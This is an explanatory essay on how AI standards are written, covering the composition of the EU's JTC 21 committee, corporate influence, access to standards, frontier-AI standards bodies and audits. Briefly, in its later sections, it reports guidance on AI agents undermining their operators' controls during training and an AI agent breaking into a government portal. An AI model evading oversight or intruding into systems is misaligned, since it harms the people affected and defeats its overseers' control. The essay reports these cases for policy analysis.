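An organisation that wants to send an expert to JTC 21 usually joins a national standards body and pays its membership fee. It also has to pay for the expert's travel and working hours, often for several years. A large company can spread this work across a department, while a charity may have to take its only AI specialist off other projects.

Large companies can also have employees in several national delegations. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company may join the national body in any country where it has a branch.

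The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be missing. On average they receive these amounts a year:

- €1.65 million for Small Business Standards
- €1.37 million for ANEC, which represents consumers
- €833,000 for ECOS, an environmental coalition
- €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)

The grants have to cover these groups' work on all standards, not only those for AI. ANEC had experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, but ECOS seems mostly to have followed the work without taking part. A Commission evaluation found that the grants offset most of the costs, although long projects, high expenses and inexperience with standards still made it hard for these groups to contribute.

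For safety researchers, the main drawback of joining standards committees is the time it takes. O'Keefe and colleagues urged more of them to join but warned them not to reallocate their very valuable time lightly. Cihon replied that AI laboratories could copy large companies and employ staff to follow the committees, bringing in a researcher only when needed. That would help the laboratories more than it would help independent researchers, who have no such staff.

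### Company influence

Companies might use their position to write rules that suit them, and they can do this without outvoting anyone by supplying the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that work often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it as the starting point for discussion. For example, if a company tests its hiring software once a year and proposes annual tests, anyone who wants monthly tests has to persuade the group to change the text.

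Sending more experts also helps a company influence a standard, since working groups decide by consensus. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier described a milder case, in which experts from the same company but different countries defended each other's comments.

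Defenders of the system reply that companies hold much of the expertise and will have to use the standards. The Commission argued that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". Safeguards include the rules on balance and appeals and the national bodies' final vote. Small Business Standards, not a large technology company, chaired the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

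The Commission also had seven officials registered as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. Their checklist included whether a requirement left room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests.

Companies' expertise is a good reason to have them on the committee, but it doesn't justify hiding who each member works for. The Commission refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this would exclude companies that make AI systems. That is true, but publishing each member's employer wouldn't exclude anyone.

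The safeguards are also weaker in practice than they appear. A right to object is useful only to an organisation that has someone at the meetings, and JTC 21 had five working groups to cover.

A headcount shows that companies had the opportunity to weaken the standards, but not whether they did. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. If he is right, the companies did not get everything they wanted, because the Commission did not accept the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality-management duty, and the committee wrote a stricter one.

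### Rights and values without a mandate

Some questions in these standards are political. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable". The members of JTC 21, who are not elected, have to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, or how much worse hiring software may perform for older applicants than for younger ones.

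The usual reply is that legislators set the aims and standards supply only the means. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, explains that the EU designed its system to keep political decisions within its own institutions. This division works fairly well for toys, where legislators decide that a toy must not choke a child and engineers work out how large its parts must be.

Aims and measures are much harder to separate for discrimination, because choosing the measure largely settles the aim. A company that measures fairness by the share of each group that gets an interview may reach a different verdict from one that measures how often qualified people in each group are rejected. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that harmonised standards had never been used to show compliance with fundamental rights, so the committee had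 no established practice to follow.

Committees often avoid the hard decision by specifying only a procedure, such as a search for bias. Shrishak warned that a company could "tick all the boxes" and still cause harm. This also strengthens the objection about democracy, because the company selling the product makes the decision instead of the committee.

Elected politicians do have some control. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it doesn't satisfy the law, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. This could stop a clearly inadequate standard, but it is less useful against one that technically meets a vague requirement.

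The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that the Commission write common specifications for concerns the standards leave out. It also suggested a benchmarking institute to take up questions JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately. In February 2026 the Commission said it wasn't planning common specifications, though it might reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

### Paying to read the rules

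Most standards are sold, often for hundreds of dollars each. Standards bodies say they need the income to develop and maintain them. But the people a standard is meant to protect may be unable to check what it requires. A rejected job applicant can read the AI Act for free, but may have to buy a standard to find out what tests the hiring software should have passed.

Exceptions in 2022 included NIST's framework and the ISO and IEC AI vocabulary, which were both free. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that anyone could also view standards incorporated into US regulations for free, and they wanted the same for the most important AI safety standards.

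Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the case for free access to standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), it ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing several harmonised standards that two non-profits had requested from the Commission, because people should have free access to the law.

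The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that this ruling therefore doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also said that it must refuse access to preparatory documents if releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

No AI Act standard had been cited when the Commission took this position. The first, EN 18286, was cited in autumn 2026 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Arthur Cox. On the Commission's reading, the public should now be entitled to see it. People can also comment on a draft standard during its public enquiry, but by then the committee has made most of its choices.

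### Attempts to widen participation

In January 2022 Larsen reported that the Oxford researchers recommended broader participation, more attention to human rights, training for non-experts and lower costs for small companies. JTC 21 set up its task group on inclusiveness a year later, after a joint initiative by ETUC and Small Business Standards.

The group helps produce a public newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) described, for example, a Commission consultation on how to report serious AI incidents. The consultation had already closed on 7 November, so readers who first learned of it there could not respond.

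Britain's AI Standards Hub opened in October 2022 to make standards easier to find and understand. The Alan Turing Institute led it, with the standards body BSI and the National Physical Laboratory as partners. The Hub offers a searchable database, training and a place for discussion. A patients' group could use it to learn which committee is writing a standard on medical AI, but would still need to find someone with the time to join the committee.

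Anyone could submit public comments to NIST without paying a membership fee. The American Civil Liberties Union (2022), for example, wrote a letter on the second draft of the AI Risk Management Framework, objecting that NIST gave communities affected by AI only a "consultative" role and arguing that they should be key decision-makers.

The ACLU also asked for guidance on collecting data without exploiting people, including when to pay them. It said people should be able to correct wrong information, contest a decision and opt out of data collection or algorithmic evaluation without penalty. It argued that explaining how a system works isn't enough, particularly if the organisation using the system writes the explanation.

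Another request was for more help deciding whether to build an AI system at all. The ACLU also wanted NIST to consider the conditions in which software is used, as well as the software itself. For example, a model trained on shopping or commuting data from before the COVID-19 pandemic might have worked well until people's habits changed, and its new errors could then fall mostly on one part of the population.

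Version 1.0 of the framework matches some of the ACLU's requests. It tells organisations to consider alternatives that don't involve AI, and includes a way for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, although other commenters or NIST's own staff may have been responsible for these points. The ACLU got much less of what it wanted on decision-making. Affected communities still inform the organisations that build and use AI, but those organisations make the decisions. The core of the framework has no step on opting out without penalty or on paying people for their data.

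Submitting a public comment takes less work than serving on a committee for years, but it favours organisations that can write a detailed letter. The ACLU's letter cites dozens of studies and refers to individual subcategories by number. A tenants' association worried about tenant-screening software would struggle to write a similar one.

### The European Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about JTC 21 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to make experts' affiliations public, have consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), the group complained on 16 July 2025 and the inquiry began on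 26 September.

Much of the dispute concerned confidentiality. CEN and CENELEC don't allow working documents to circulate outside the bodies involved. Under their code of conduct, participants also must not reveal who else took part or whom they work for. As the Commission quotes it, this rule covers only information that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. The campaign group's shortened quotation leaves out these limits. Even so, one non-profit participant believed the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

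The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own internal rules, and that it checks the finished standards. CEN and CENELEC said they had already done more than usual to inform the public, with a website for the committee and a LinkedIn group.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work on the standards and tries to include more groups. But she considered the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue, given the standards' legal status and possible effect on fundamental rights. She noted that the Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards and had left open whether the public interest could also require disclosure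 of documents from the drafting process. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the organisations developing harmonised AI standards. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply. The request came about six weeks after EN 18286 took legal effect, too late to make the drafting of that standard more transparent. JTC 21 was still working on most of the others.

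## Could standard-setting keep pace with the most capable systems?

The European committee on AI took more than two years to draft its first standard for the AI Act. A frontier AI developer may release several new models in that time. Readers of the August 2022 essay by O'Keefe and colleagues disagreed about whether standards could influence the leading developers at all, and about whether trying would make a race between them more dangerous.

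### The dispute in 2022

Cihon welcomed the essay but saw standards' difficulty in influencing the "vanguard" as a key limitation. Leading companies develop a good practice, and a standard then spreads it to everyone else. A hospital group that has never tested a chatbot can copy a test that OpenAI already uses, but OpenAI learns little from a standard that describes its own test. This is a serious problem for alignment, because the leading developers matter most and have no proven method to pass on. Cihon thought standards could still help, but only by working in an unusual way.

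Another, more pessimistic commenter suspected that a developer would have to go beyond any standard to be safe, so complying with "paragraph 23 subsection d" would only be a distraction. The commenter added that standards might slow down the most responsible developers while an irresponsible one ignored them and won the race to artificial general intelligence.

The worry about racing applies mainly to voluntary standards and to laws that cover only some competitors, because a rule that binds every developer slows them all. The worry about distraction is harder to answer. If a standard falls far short of what safety requires, a careful company spends time on compliance that it could have spent on better precautions.

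Someone who worked on standards replied that standards had already solved very hard coordination problems, such as getting all major web browsers to read the same pages. This person expected leading AI companies to cooperate because they have money, face public scrutiny and want to look responsible. A sceptic answered that web protocols had countless security flaws, which engineers often patched only after something went wrong. The discussion then turned to the Signal encryption protocol. WhatsApp, Skype and other services use it, and its many users have a strong interest in fixing any weakness quickly. The sceptic accepted that standards can help with security, but still expected them to distract people from alignment.

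Web companies and router makers follow common protocols out of self-interest, so neither example is very close to AI safety. The discussion's more modest hopes are easier to defend, namely that standards could steer research, restrict what systems may access and support international monitoring. For example, a committee doesn't need to understand alignment better than the leading developers do to write a rule on internet access.

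One commenter warned against hastily standardising a technology that later loses to a rival. In the "protocol wars" over computer networks, ISO backed a set of standards called OSI, but the internet was built on the rival TCP/IP protocols. A committee that works faster is also more likely to pick the wrong method.

### The new standards body

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted someone to study whether existing standards bodies were suited to transformative AI and, if they weren't, to design a new one. They worried that participants could use the existing bodies' elaborate procedures to distract, obscure and delay. Cihon agreed that a dedicated body could make sense if its members cared about alignment. Cihon suggested it might be set up through the Joint Development Foundation, which offers groups a ready-made legal structure for writing standards.

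The essay lists seven features for such a body:

- Focus. Its bylaws and leadership would keep it working on the safety of transformative AI.
- Openness. Anyone could read its standards for free, in several languages. A commenter pointed out that 22,526 people had signed a petition for free or affordable access to standards in Australia, while New Zealand's government already paid to make building standards free.
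- Speed. It could start or revise a standard very quickly.
- Calibrated claims. It would tell users how much each standard, properly applied, reduces the worst risks.
- Several layers. Besides requirements for the AI system, there would be requirements for the organisation. A company would have to make extensive good-faith efforts to find and fix safety problems, and couldn't conclude that its system was safe because it had completed a checklist.
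- Low cost. How-to guides would make the standards cheaper to apply.
- Accreditation. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) would accredit the body, which would make it more credible.

The promise to make calibrated claims is the most original of these and probably the hardest to keep. Hardly anyone in 2022 could have estimated how much a particular practice reduced the chance of a catastrophe, so an honest standards body would have had to list the effect of most of its standards as "unknown". Even that would be useful, because buyers and officials can easily mistake a certificate for proof of safety.

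Accreditation also makes it harder for a standards body to stay focused and work quickly. An accredited body would have to be open to all interested parties, so a company that dismisses catastrophic risk could join and object. A closed group of safety researchers would move faster, but American agencies would have less reason to adopt its standards. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted both due process and a faster turnaround, but left the details for later research.

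### Lessons from five other industries

Two research centres in Washington looked for answers in older fields. One was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and its partner was the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Between July and October 2022 they held five workshop sessions with people from universities, companies, non-profits and governments. They studied banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) drew the lessons together in *Repurposing the Wheel*.

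The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, can take 10 to 12 years to make a new rule, while NIST took about four years to revise its Cybersecurity Framework. Narayanan and colleagues considered NIST's pace too slow for AI. They proposed that NIST add an online portal to its AI framework, where companies could report new capabilities as they appeared.

Green building offered a faster model of standard-setting. The US Green Building Council, a private non-profit, runs the LEED standard outside any regulatory process, so it can update the standard quickly. Property developers adopted LEED without any legal requirement, and the US government later used it as a baseline for its own buildings. The Council is a close precedent for the body that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted.

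Researchers found that LEED-compliant buildings caused 50% less greenhouse gas through water use than conventional ones, 48% less through solid waste and 5% less through transport. But resource-efficient buildings also save their owners money, whereas an AI company that delays a model for further tests gives up revenue and may never find out whether the delay prevented any harm.

Companies may do only the minimum that a flexible standard allows. An international banking standard lets the largest banks choose, within a range, how large a buffer they hold against failure. According to a presenter, banks typically choose the riskier end because it is more profitable. An AI standard that allowed between 50 and 500 hours of red teaming would probably lead many companies to do only 50. Standards that let a company set its own risk tolerance, as ISO/IEC 42001 largely does, have no lower limit.

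The medical-device session was the most relevant to fast-changing models. In the United States, a device can avoid a full review if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Each small modification may look harmless, but after many of them the product can be quite different from the tested version. Regulators call this "predicate creep". AI developers modify their models constantly, and nobody can reliably predict which changes matter. The report therefore recommended that US agencies define which changes, alone or together, require a new test.

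A standard could require a new test whenever a developer has substantially increased training or given a model new tools. This is a better response to the problem of pace than simply writing standards faster, because nobody can describe in 2026 what a model of 2029 will be able to do. Such a rule might last for several generations of models.

The workshops also covered public pressure. Three times a year, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Of 98 listed countries, 72 had improved their systems and left the lists. Narayanan and colleagues wanted the G7 to discuss a similar body for AI, which would list companies as well as countries. The comparison makes the idea look somewhat stronger than it is, because other countries may scrutinise a country's transactions more closely if it is on the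 worst list. An AI company might suffer only bad publicity unless customers or governments also acted.

CSET also asked NIST, among its eleven recommendations, to support testbeds for checking whether AI standards work. This would have addressed one of the biggest weaknesses in the case for standards, the lack of evidence that they reduce harm.

### Who wrote the rules for frontier models

The companies wrote the first detailed rules themselves. The UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. According to METR, twelve companies had done so by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

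A company can update its own policy at any time, so it can keep pace with new systems, but it can also remove commitments that have become inconvenient. An updated version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning that one company gains little by stopping if the others continue.

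Both sides of the 2022 argument could cite this episode. The pessimist had predicted that careful developers would bear a burden that careless ones avoided. But Anthropic's promise bound only Anthropic, so the episode also suggests that a shared, enforceable rule would work better.

Companies also write guidance together. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers test models for abilities that could help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks, and for some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The Forum calls this description a snapshot because the science is advancing quickly.

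Governments created specialist institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warned that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that dangers now emerged while companies were still developing a model. The institute wanted to help industry work out better practices that could later inform formal standards, but it did not seek to make them mandatory.

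NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents undermine their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the advice covers detecting such behaviour, shutting it down, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work and notifying the government. The guidance built on a May workshop and took about five months. An ISO/IEC project that began in May would normally still have been a working draft when the guidance was issued.

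The institutes' weakness is that they depend on access, because they can't develop good tests for models they aren't allowed to examine. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes the British institute's arrangements with developers as voluntary. In October 2026 the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute had said that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

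Legislators have turned some of these practices into legal duties. The EU's AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models, and independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to comply. California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent audits from 2028. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that Australia announced plans in November 2026 for a dedicated regulator, rapid incident reporting and independent evaluations, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health-statistics portal in June. Despite the word "mandated" in the headline, Australia doesn't expect to legislate until early 2027.

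### A standards body planned by AI companies

In September 2026, four years after O'Keefe and colleagues outlined a new standards body, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027. According to Stan (2026), who relayed the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Information relied on unnamed sources, and The Next Web, which published Stan's article, had not verified the report.

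SAFA would focus on advanced AI, as the 2022 essay recommended, and a small group of companies could probably agree on a text quickly. The companies modeled SAFA on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, but Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers were still unclear. A federal agency also supervises FINRA. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but gave up on it when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

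It was also unclear which companies SAFA would cover. SAFA would decide which models needed an evaluation, and Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, according to a Chinese account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). Some people in the industry feared that the standards would make it harder for competitors to enter the market. ETV Bharat also reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards (*Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). If Meta stayed outside, the other companies would again have to worry about a rival that had not accepted the same limits.

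Antitrust law is another obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues counted the legal protection for genuine standard-setting as an advantage, but warned safety researchers to be careful when sharing practices across companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let the leading laboratories coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned of "moat digging", meaning established companies might use the rules to keep others out.

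Both he and Amodei have a point. A common method for testing models looks like ordinary standard-setting. An agreement about how quickly to build more capable models would restrict competition, but it is also the kind of agreement that might slow a race.

### What auditors will check

An auditor in Illinois will need something to compare a company with, and the easiest choice is the company's own safety framework. The auditor could check whether the company ran the tests it had promised and whether anyone overruled the results. This would be useful because written promises haven't always led to thorough testing, but a company that promised little would pass easily.

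Auditors could also borrow criteria from the EU code of practice or ISO/IEC 42001, or write their own. If each auditing firm wrote its own, companies could hire the most lenient auditor. The CSET and CNAS workshops had warned of this problem with certifiers and recommended accreditation bodies to keep them consistent.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a system modeled on financial auditing, in which an independent body would set standards, inspect the auditors and investigate failures. Until governments create formal requirements, AI companies, customers, investors and insurers could press for compliance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers are well placed to help because they have an incentive to weigh speed, thoroughness and evidence against one another. This is plausible for a failed payment system or a data leak but less convincing for a pandemic, because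 an insurer won't pay for losses beyond its policy limit.

Audit laws are therefore likely to bring standards back, though perhaps not formal ones. SAFA might write the criteria and certify the people who apply them. In that case, the companies facing the audits would have helped decide what counts as a pass. ISO and IEC have a more balanced process, but a project started in 2026 would normally finish in 2029, too late for the first audits in Illinois.

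### Should traditional bodies leave the frontier to others?

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work for competing institutions. They concluded that bodies such as ISO should handle "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand fairly well, and that newer institutions, including industry consortia and government safety institutes, should write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems.

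Under one proposal, ISO would write lasting rules for advanced AI and another organisation would keep the tests for them current. The argument for this depends on a difference between AI and ordinary products. An international standard for shipping containers gives all the dimensions and strength requirements a manufacturer needs. A standard for advanced AI might require developers to evaluate a model for bias, but they would still need a particular test, which could go out of date while a committee was discussing it.

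One alternative Roberts and Ziosi considered was for new organisations to replace the traditional bodies completely, as largely happened with internet standards. But internet companies had to agree on protocols for their products to work together, while AI companies have much less reason to agree on strong safety rules. Traditional bodies already have links to governments and certifiers, who can give AI companies a reason to agree.

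The traditional bodies could also use existing shortcuts, such as the ISO and IEC procedure that lets an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi thought that even this was slow compared with AI development, and that less scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process. They also found in interviews that wider participation could slow the work, because newcomers who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that others had nearly settled.

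Roberts and Ziosi studied only fairness in large language models and don't claim that their findings apply everywhere. Fairness is unusual because countries disagree about the goal. One interviewee said that a rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in the United States would be illegal to use in Britain. Governments agree much more readily that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone make a biological weapon. A committee working on that risk would have fewer arguments about values but the same difficulty keeping its tests up to date.

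*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that existing standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 mainly address narrow AI systems, and that rapid change has prevented a stable scientific consensus on frontier models. Standards committees work by consensus, so they can do little to settle questions on which experts disagree.

According to the same paper, some new safety practices for frontier AI don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it. ISO's guidance, for instance, starts with a system's purpose and context, whereas frontier developers often start with a dangerous ability that the model might have in any context. This complicates the proposed division of labour, because a detailed specification from a safety institute might not fit under a general ISO standard without changes to one of them.

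The institutions that would take over standard-setting for the most capable systems have their own weaknesses. Companies can change their policies overnight, consortia answer to their members, and safety institutes rely on voluntary access. Traditional standards bodies at least have rules on balance and appeals, although many people can't afford to use them. Roberts and Ziosi wanted closer partnerships partly for this reason, but found that standards bodies had only weak links with the safety institutes.

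*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes the opposing case that formal bodies should shorten their procedures and give priority to subjects such as AI agents and the protocols that connect them. Otherwise, it argues, companies will establish their own standards first, and everyone else will find it very hard to change them. The paper suggests combining the quick trial and error of open-source software with formal approval at the end.

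This is a good plan for the protocols, because companies want their agents to work with other companies' products. It could also help safety indirectly, for example if a common protocol required every agent to identify itself and its owner. It is less promising for limits on dangerous models, where disagreement causes delay as well as procedure. NIST has tried to save time with "Zero Drafts", preliminary texts that it prepares with outside comments and offers to standards bodies. But even a perfect first draft would need almost nine months of votes and comments at ISO and IEC.

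Formal standards bodies are still developing AI standards. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming. *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* (Ler, 2026) reports that more than 250 experts were due to attend the committee meeting that discussed it. The head of Singapore's media and technology regulator told them that standards must keep pace with AI. Singapore had already published a testing toolkit and a starter kit for applications built on language models, according to *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (IDM, 2026).

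The proposal is a practical test of Roberts and Ziosi's advice, because red teaming methods are still changing quickly. It is meant to make results comparable and easier to reproduce, but a regulator or auditor would still have to decide which results are acceptable. If the project takes the usual three years, a list of specific attacks would be out of date before publication. Rules on who may test, how many attempts they make and what they record would probably last longer.
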